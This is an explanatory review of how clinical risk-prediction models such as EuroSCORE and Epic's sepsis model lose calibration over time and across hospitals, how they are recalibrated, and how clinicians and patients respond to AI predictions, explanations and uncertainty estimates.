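The EuroSCORE model estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers checked it on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of that period, its average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, but deaths had fallen to 2.8%. The AUC, a measure of discrimination, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) use this and other cases to argue that a model's good performance at one hospital in one period is weak evidence of its performance at another hospital or in a later period. Calibration usually worsens more than discrimination when a model is used in a new place or a later year.

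### Why predictions go wrong in new patients

The simplest cause is a different outcome rate. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, on predicting coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease, reports that 2.4% of patients in Suzhou and 9.7% in Fuzhou had them, so the odds are 4.4 times as high in Fuzhou. The table applies the reasoning from the earlier two-hospital example to a model calibrated at the lower rate.

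| Prediction calibrated at a rate of 2.4% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction at a rate of 9.7% | 4% | 19% | 52% |

Adding the same constant, about 1.5, to every patient's log-odds corrects all three predictions. The researchers likewise updated only the intercept of their model.

A change in the kinds of patients is harder to correct. If a model is right about elderly patients, treating more of them should produce more high predictions without causing a problem. EuroSCORE's predictions rose partly because patients were getting older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. But anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare were improving at the same time, which may have made surgeons more willing to operate on such patients. With better care, patients of the same age and medical history faced a lower risk than before.

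Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, used a 2015 survey of US school students to build a score for the probability that a student had attempted suicide in the past year, then applied it unchanged to later surveys. By 2023, changes in students' other answers alone would have raised the rate of attempts by 1.9 percentage points. But students had a lower risk on average than students who had given the same answers in 2015, which reduced the rate by 1.0 points. The rate therefore rose by 0.9 points, and the score overestimated risk even though attempts had become more common.

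Measurement and coding also differ. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients matched on age, sex and other personal characteristics, and to 0.52, barely better than guessing, when they also matched the scanner model and the urgency of the order. Such a network's predictions could change when a hospital buys a new scanner. Better recording can also make predictions less accurate. If a model learned the risk associated with diabetes from records that listed only severe cases, its predictions would be too high for patients with mild cases once those cases were recorded.

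Using a model can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk without extra treatment. Doctors act on this prediction and treat them, which prevents half of the 200 expected outcomes. In a calibration check, the observed rate is now 10%, so the model appears to overestimate risk twofold. If the hospital recalibrates the predictions to 10% and doctors treat only patients above 15%, these patients no longer get the extra treatment and the expected number of outcomes returns to 200.

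### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that warns of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was only 0.63, and its calibration was poor. When set to alert at a score of 6 or more, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

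Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which don't precisely define sepsis or when it starts. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

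Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the second version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

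The new model's scores range from 0 to 100 and look like percentages. For each health system, the table shows the alert threshold that would catch 60% of patients with sepsis, and how often a score at or above that threshold preceded sepsis during the same stay.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
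| Scores above it that preceded sepsis | 13% | 26% | 14% | 24% |

If a score of 37 meant a 37% risk, sepsis would follow at least 37% of scores of 37 or more. At Emory, it followed 14% of such scores. The percentage was below the threshold in all four systems, though only slightly in Michigan. The gap was widest at Emory and MetroHealth, where the model ranked patients best.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, confirm that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. They ran the second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern US, without showing the scores to clinicians. They compared the scores with three standard definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3, used in research; SEP-1, for hospital quality reports; and the Adult Sepsis Event, for public health surveillance.

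| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

These calibration errors are higher than the 0.029, 0.012 and 0.020 that would result from predicting 0% for everyone. In each column, the sepsis rate and the ECE add up to about 8%, as expected if the scores averaged about 8% and were too high across the whole range. Some of the excess may come from the analysis. The model produces a score every 15 minutes, and keeping only the highest score from each stay would exaggerate risk even if the individual scores were calibrated.

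False alarms are a practical problem. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Alerts are also less useful if they come after a doctor has noticed the problem. Dutta and colleagues found no loss of AUC for Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order. But when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test often used when sepsis is suspected, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They overlooked this result when they concluded that performance didn't decline significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis.

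### Two decades of data from veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs hospitals across the country with shared records, which makes slow changes easier to see. Researchers trained several models on its 2003 admissions to predict kidney injury in hospital, then tracked the models' performance until 2012. The AUC stayed around 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated risk as the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

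Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, compared seven types of model on these data and on deaths within 30 days of admission. Random forests and neural networks lost less calibration than most of the regressions, perhaps because they captured more of the differences between kinds of patients. They did lose some, so a more flexible model may need correcting less often but still needs checking.

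*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) tested what regular maintenance involves. The team trained random forests on 2013 operations to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then followed the models through 2023, with 1.74 million operations in total. Software compared predictions with outcomes as they came in, raised an alarm when calibration got worse, and chose the smallest recalibration that the recent data justified.

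Over the ten years, the software recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. All three needed a correction in 2014, the first year after training. The readmission model needed two corrections in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted surgery. An annual check would have been too slow for the readmission model in some years and unnecessary in others.

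The software corrected each model for the whole population, which sometimes narrowed the differences in performance between groups and sometimes widened them. Suppose a model predicts 10% for everyone, and the true risk falls to 8% for men but stays at 10% for women. With nine men for every woman, recalibration lowers the prediction to 8.2%. The error for men shrinks from 2 points to 0.2, but the prediction for women, which was correct, is now 1.8 points too low.

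### Changing the intercept, the slope or the whole model

Hospitals can correct a model by changing its calibration intercept, changing both the intercept and the slope, or refitting it. Refitting estimates every weight again, so it can correct for a predictor whose meaning has changed, but it needs far more data.

The precision of a new intercept depends more on the number of outcomes than on the number of patients. For a rare outcome, the standard error is roughly 1/√(number of outcomes). With 25 outcomes it is 0.2, so the corrected odds could easily be off by 20%. With 100 outcomes it is 0.1, and with 400 it is 0.05.

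Ma and colleagues tested all three corrections with different amounts of new data. With 250 students, of whom about 19 to 27 had attempted suicide, refitting lowered the AUC by about 0.04 and worsened the Brier score compared with leaving the old score unchanged. Changing the intercept gave a better Brier score and AUC than refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey year. For samples of 1,000 students, the table shows how often each method achieved close calibration (an intercept within 0.10 of 0 and a slope between 0.90 and 1.10).

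| | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New intercept | 88% | 80% | 84% | 76% |
| New intercept and slope | 84% | 76% | 72% | 66% |
| Refitting | 22% | 54% | 68% | 70% |

With 2,000 students, replacing only the intercept was enough in 92% to 100% of repetitions. In 2021 the old score was already well calibrated, and small updates mostly added noise.

This was a favourable case for changing the intercept, because the old score's calibration slope stayed between 0.99 and 1.02. It was also a school survey about past behaviour rather than a hospital model predicting future events. Clinical models can have much worse slopes, and *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* reports slopes of 2.78 to 3.53 for intensive care mortality models that ranked patients well. Where such a model gives one patient twice the odds of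 another, the real ratio is about 7 to 12, and changing the intercept cannot correct this. The article recommends Platt scaling on 6 to 12 months of the hospital's own admissions, followed by quarterly checks. A hospital can do this without access to the model's internal workings, which matters for commercial software.

Refitting has also done poorly elsewhere. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that every kind of regular updating was better than none, but that refitting never outperformed recalibration and often needed much more data to match it. To avoid unnecessary changes, *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* proposes a series of statistical tests. The first checks whether a refitted model fits the new data significantly better than the original. If it doesn't, the original is kept. Otherwise, further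 tests are used to choose the simplest update that fits about as well as refitting. These tests can miss a real problem, however, when there are few outcomes.

A model may need several corrections at once when it is used in another country. OxSATS, developed from Swedish records, estimates the risk of suicide in the year after a person goes to hospital for self-harm. In *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide*, Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026) applied it to 16,130 people in Oxford, 106 of whom died by suicide within a year. It ranked people by risk nearly as well as in Sweden, but only 57 people died for every 100 deaths it predicted.

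The Oxford data differed from the Swedish data in more than their lower suicide rate. They lacked one predictor, recent psychiatric medication, so the researchers assigned everyone the Swedish average. Swedish records listed a psychiatric diagnosis for 44% of people, whereas Oxford clinicians, using a narrower definition, recorded a mental health problem for 15%. After recalibration, the ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 1.00, which is almost guaranteed if the researchers recalibrated and checked the model on the same people, as they appear to have done. The confidence interval, 0.77 to 1.25, better indicates how much can be concluded from 106 deaths.

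### Whether uncertainty estimates gave warning

None of these studies tested whether second-order uncertainty rose before or during a failure. Their confidence intervals describe measures such as the AUC, not individual patients' risks. Such tests are generally rare. Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in *Show and tell*, searched nine leading medical informatics journals from 2010 to 2023 and found that 3.7% of machine-learning articles reported external validation, 0.3% dealt with quantifying uncertainty, and 0.01% did both, which is about one article out of roughly 6,500. The search covered only titles, abstracts and keywords, so it probably missed some relevant articles.

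Uncertainty estimates would probably not have helped with EuroSCORE, because the model's inputs did not record the improvements in care. A method that flags unfamiliar patients is more likely to help when the inputs change abruptly. Early in the pandemic, for instance, changes in patients' characteristics and symptoms raised one sepsis model's alerts by 43%, according to Davis and colleagues. Counting alerts was enough to notice the problem, and the hospital temporarily switched the model off.

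Comparing predictions with outcomes can detect both kinds of failure, but only after the outcomes are known. That takes a month for deaths after surgery, a year for OxSATS, and ten years for a model of cardiovascular risk. By then, the patients who received the wrong predictions have been treated or sent home.

### What reporting standards ask for

TRIPOD, the main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, covers what researchers should publish, not how accurate a model must be. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, an extension for data from several hospitals or studies, recommends that researchers describe any recalibration, including for particular populations or settings. It also repeats TRIPOD's advice to evaluate a model on new data before updating it. Without that evaluation, readers can't tell how poorly the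 original model performed.

The 2024 version for machine learning, TRIPOD+AI, recommends reporting calibration as well as discrimination. Lagerberg and colleagues followed it in reporting calibration as a continuous measure without a pass mark. This is sensible because a calibration error that hardly matters in deciding on a follow-up phone call may matter a great deal in deciding on surgery. But practice lags behind the guidelines. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a 2025 review, found that only 28% of external validations and 5% of development studies properly assessed both calibration and discrimination.

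Legal and technical standards use broader terms. In the European AI Act, as Marconi and Cabitza describe it, validation mainly means confirming before deployment that a trained system performs as expected. They also quote the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under any circumstances". Whether a model meets such a definition depends on how performance is measured. For example, EuroSCORE maintained its AUC for a decade but not its calibration.

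### Missing outcomes and missing comparisons

Hospital records show what staff measured and did, which is not always what happened to the patient. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If the model correctly flags a patient whom doctors then fail to treat, the alert counts as false. An alert can also prompt the culture and antibiotics that turn an uncertain case into recorded sepsis, which makes the model look more accurate. The sepsis rate didn't change when the new version replaced the old one, but the old version had also been sending alerts, so the earlier rate was subject to the same influence.

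Epic advises against using the new model's scores in the first hour if a blood count isn't available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system. Emergency doctors would still have had to treat them without a usable score.

Outcomes can be uncertain because it isn't always clear whether a death was a suicide. The Oxford figure of 57 deaths for every 100 predicted includes deaths of undetermined intent. Counting only confirmed suicides lowers it to 41. The right correction to the model depends on how many of the undetermined deaths were suicides, which can't be established from the records.

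Observation also rarely shows whether a model helped anyone, because there is no comparable group of patients treated without it. Dutta and colleagues cite a hospital where the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after it introduced alerts based on the Epic model. They warn that staff may simply have started to recognise milder cases. Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis patients a year, of whom 20 die. After the alerts begin, it also records 60 milder cases, of whom 2 die. Even if the alerts save no one, recorded mortality falls from 20% to 14%, and the odds of death fall by more than a third.

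## Experiments with clinicians and patients

Researchers can give clinicians similar cases with and without a model's output, a comparison that hospital records usually lack. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A study has to measure both, because a doctor who accepts every prediction follows all the correct advice but never catches an error.

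### Uncertainty scores and wrong predictions

In August 2026, *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* reported a study in which five medical experts reviewed nine images of blood cells. They saw each image with the model's classification and an uncertainty score, and rated how much they agreed. They then saw an explanation highlighting the parts of the image that made the model uncertain, and said whether it changed their confidence in the prediction.

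The model was wrong about six of the images, and experts agreed with it in 12 of their 30 responses to those images. The researchers conclude that uncertainty scores alone don't prevent overreliance. But they had chosen three of the six images for their low uncertainty scores, which were misleading because the model was wrong. The experts might also have made some of the same mistakes without the model.

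*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compares physicians who saw an AI system's suggested diagnoses with physicians for whom the system ran hidden in the background. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it made a matching error in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), and those who couldn't see it did so in 19 of 47 (40%). Much of the agreement with wrong advice would therefore have happened without it. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19).

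In the blood cell study, the explanations tended to raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty scores. For wrong predictions with low scores, the effect was mixed, and confidence rose in 4 of 15 responses. In all four, the expert said the explanation matched their own sources of uncertainty. Every expert saw the explanation second, so a second look at the image may account for some of the changes. The study recorded changes in confidence but not in diagnosis.

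### Explanations of a biased model

A much larger randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), had already tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model's errors. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. They saw two cases without a model, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one.

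Half the participants also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

The table gives the change in accuracy from the baseline of 73.0%, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

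| | Predictions only | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, accuracy was 2.3 points higher with heatmaps than without them (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps didn't undo the harm, although the study can't rule out a partial benefit.

Half of the model's predictions in this experiment came from the biased version, far more than a hospital would knowingly accept. If the effects stayed the same for any mix of cases, predictions without heatmaps would do more harm than good once about 20% of them were biased. With heatmaps, the threshold would be about 33%.

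Heatmaps may add little even when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when heatmaps were added, but the gain from heatmaps wasn't significant. The review rated only 16% of its studies as having a low risk of bias.

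### Explanations in words

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, by then an old model. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan.

| | Diagnosis with little or no explanation | List of five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
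|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's first choice | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over the group without AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Radiologists followed correct advice | 81% to 90% | 75% to 88% | 91% to 94% |
| Radiologists followed wrong advice | 25% to 31% | 63% to 80% | 30% |

(The ranges are for cases where the explanation was itself correct or incorrect.)

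Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists shown this reasoning followed wrong advice less often than those shown the list of five, but about as rarely as those given little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors therefore holds only in comparison with the list.

Part of the gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when asked to reason step by step. The reasoning had no significant benefit when the researchers looked only at cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong. However, that comparison left out cases where AI support made a larger difference, and the reasoning still showed a benefit in a regression that adjusted for the correctness of the advice.

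### Using a probability as advice

Even a calibrated probability helps only if doctors combine it correctly with what they already know. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that giving radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them background information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own evidence.

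To illustrate the second mistake, suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray quadruples the odds. A radiologist who sees the shadow should estimate a 31% risk. If the model also predicts 31% because of the same shadow, the estimate should stay at 31%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as separate evidence would quadruple the odds again and estimate 64%.

According to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the radiologists knew the predictions were well calibrated, yet many overrode confident predictions with their own less accurate judgments.

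*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) used public data from the same research to examine which radiologists benefit from AI. Across 227 radiologists, agreement with a panel of five experts rose from 90.09% to 90.61% with AI. Some radiologists saw the predictions only when reviewing the same cases a second time, so practice may explain part of the rise. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more, by about 0.5 points for each standard deviation closer. When Martin measured calibration by binned ECE instead, the association was weaker and no longer significant.

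Badly wrong risk estimates can lead clinicians to make worse decisions. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written breast imaging cases with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Each case had two versions, one with an appropriate estimate and one with a wrong estimate 33 to 80 points away from it. Residents chose the right next step in 84.0% of cases with appropriate estimates and 67.3% of cases with wrong ones.

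Almost all of this difference came from residents in their first three years, whose accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. For cancers, their accuracy fell from 92% (23 of 25 responses) to 48% (12 of 25). More advanced residents were about 90% accurate either way. The experiment had no condition without AI, so it can't separate the benefit of a good estimate from the harm of a bad one. The estimates also came with a written interpretation, which may have influenced residents as much as the number.

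Clinicians seem to respond to the model's stated confidence. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed breast ultrasound images to 28 clinicians. When the model's highest probability was below 90%, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no probability. However, all participants went through the conditions in the same order, and images with low probabilities were probably harder, which could itself have slowed them down.

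Rezaeian and colleagues also inferred that high probabilities led to overreliance from a statistically significant 1.5-point fall in accuracy. This result is doubtful because they report a much larger fall of 8.7 points for low probabilities as not significant, which implies a standard error about 30 times as large as the one for high probabilities. For trust and agreement, the two standard errors are almost equal, so the accuracy figures may contain a mistake.

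### Trust and confidence as outcomes

Many studies measure how clinicians feel about a model's advice instead of whether they use it well. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI system had drawn on MRI scans. Seeing the system's uncertainty raised their average trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut review time from 45 to 39 seconds. Neither result shows whether the physicians noticed more of the bad outlines, which they should have trusted less.

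*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) found that clinicians became significantly more confident when using the copilot but not significantly more accurate. With only 16 clinicians, the study could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, participants were right in 62.5% of cases when the system they used suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't, but their confidence did not vary with whether the system was right.

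Reported trust also does not reliably predict behaviour. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes an experiment on strep throat in which greater agreement with the AI went along with lower reported trust. Because the AI was always correct, the experiment couldn't test whether doctors would override bad advice.

Patient outcomes would be a better measure, but they are hard to obtain from written cases because nobody's treatment depends on the answer. Spitzer and colleagues, for example, counted correct diagnoses but didn't assess how much harm the wrong ones could cause.

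### Whether to show patients an interval

Some calculators already display the uncertainty of a risk estimate, though Riley and colleagues don't recommend that doctors always discuss it with patients. For a hypothetical 54-year-old with a head injury, the CRASH calculator gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval from 48% to 69%. A similar calculator, IMPACT, gives only a single figure.

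The argument for telling patients about a prediction's uncertainty is that some will ask how sure the doctor is, and a very wide interval may be a reason to set the model aside or look for other information. Patient groups consulted by Riley and colleagues generally wanted to know the uncertainty. A member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a cancer that mostly affects children and young adults, recalled a consultant giving a 70% chance of survival. This person thought that knowing the interval might have changed the treatment, but accepted that some families wouldn't want the information, particularly if only one treatment was available. These comments show that some patients want intervals, but don't show that patients understand them or make better decisions with them.

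The main objection to giving patients an interval is that one probability is hard enough to understand. A patient with a 30% risk of dying already has to accept that nobody knows whether they will be among the 30 in 100 who die. An interval adds uncertainty about the 30% itself. Many people would also rather bet on a known 50% chance than on a chance they know nothing about. The International Patient Decision Aids Standards collaboration advises caution because this uncertainty can be distressing and hard to understand, and the best way to explain it isn't known. An earlier review by Politi and colleagues found that people's reactions may depend on their personality, their values and how the information is presented.

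Riley and colleagues give the example of a 0.5% risk of prostate cancer with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old with other illnesses might find this low enough to skip a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old might worry about the 10% and ask for more tests. Only the average risk should matter for an immediate choice between biopsy and no biopsy, but the interval can show that 0.5% isn't the average. If the log-odds follow a bell curve with this interval as its middle 95%, the average risk is about 2%.

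### Which formats people can use

Riley and colleagues suggest expressing an interval as a range of people, for example that between 78 and 100 out of 100 patients with the same estimated risk will have a recurrence. They have not tested this wording, and they call for more research on communication.

*Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025) surveyed 42 nurses about graphs of prediction intervals. The nurses disliked the simplest intervals, which they found unclear and of little clinical value. One nurse would have been more inclined to use the tool if the range had been smaller, but a narrower interval is better only if it still contains the right answer as often as it should.

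Uncertainty can also be shown as a set of possible answers. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial outside medicine. People were more accurate with conformal sets, which get larger when the model is less certain, than with fixed-size sets that had the same guarantee of containing the right answer. The radiology experiment always listed five diagnoses, so radiologists could not infer the model's uncertainty from the length of the list.

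However, prediction sets leave out information that a doctor may need. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined. In the earlier intensive care example, the set contains both outcomes for any risk from 40% to 60%. A doctor who acts at 50% can't tell from that set whether a patient's risk is above or below the threshold.

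### Letting the model refer cases

A model can use its uncertainty to select which cases to leave to a doctor, without showing that uncertainty to anyone. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know".

Kompa and colleagues describe a rule for when a model should abstain. The penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one, and α for abstaining. If the model's most likely answer has probability *p*, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so the model should abstain when *p* is below 1 − α. With α = 0.2, it answers only when *p* is at least 0.8. The rule depends on calibration, because an overconfident model that assigns 90% probability to answers that are right 70% of the time would answer when it should abstain. The rule also gives every error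 the same penalty, so a hospital would have to change the penalties if missing a disease is worse than a false alarm.

*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* tested referral on chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. The model was more accurate than physicians on the easier X-rays and less accurate on the harder ones. Having the model read every X-ray first and refer those with uncertain predictions to physicians was more accurate than either alone.

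Invented figures for 1,000 X-rays show how this can work and what it costs:

| | Errors on 800 clear X-rays | Errors on 200 uncertain X-rays | Total errors | X-rays read by doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 40 | 80 | 120 | 0 |
| Doctors alone | 80 | 40 | 120 | 1,000 |
| Model refers uncertain X-rays | 40 | 40 | 80 | 200 |

Doctors would read a fifth of the X-rays, but these would be the hardest, so the work would probably take more than a fifth of the time needed to read every X-ray. Referring more X-rays would reduce errors only if doctors were more accurate than the model on the additional ones.

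Agarwal and colleagues similarly conclude from their experiment that, unless radiologists can learn to combine AI predictions with their own evidence correctly, it is best to assign each case to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

For hospitals that want doctors to make every decision, *Just how sure are you?* (2026) recommends hiding the model's advice when the model's confidence is low. Its reason is that doctors have to check every suggestion, and ruling out a confident but wrong one takes extra work.

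Neither arrangement catches high-confidence errors, such as those a model might make if it had learned to diagnose pneumonia in everyone over 80.
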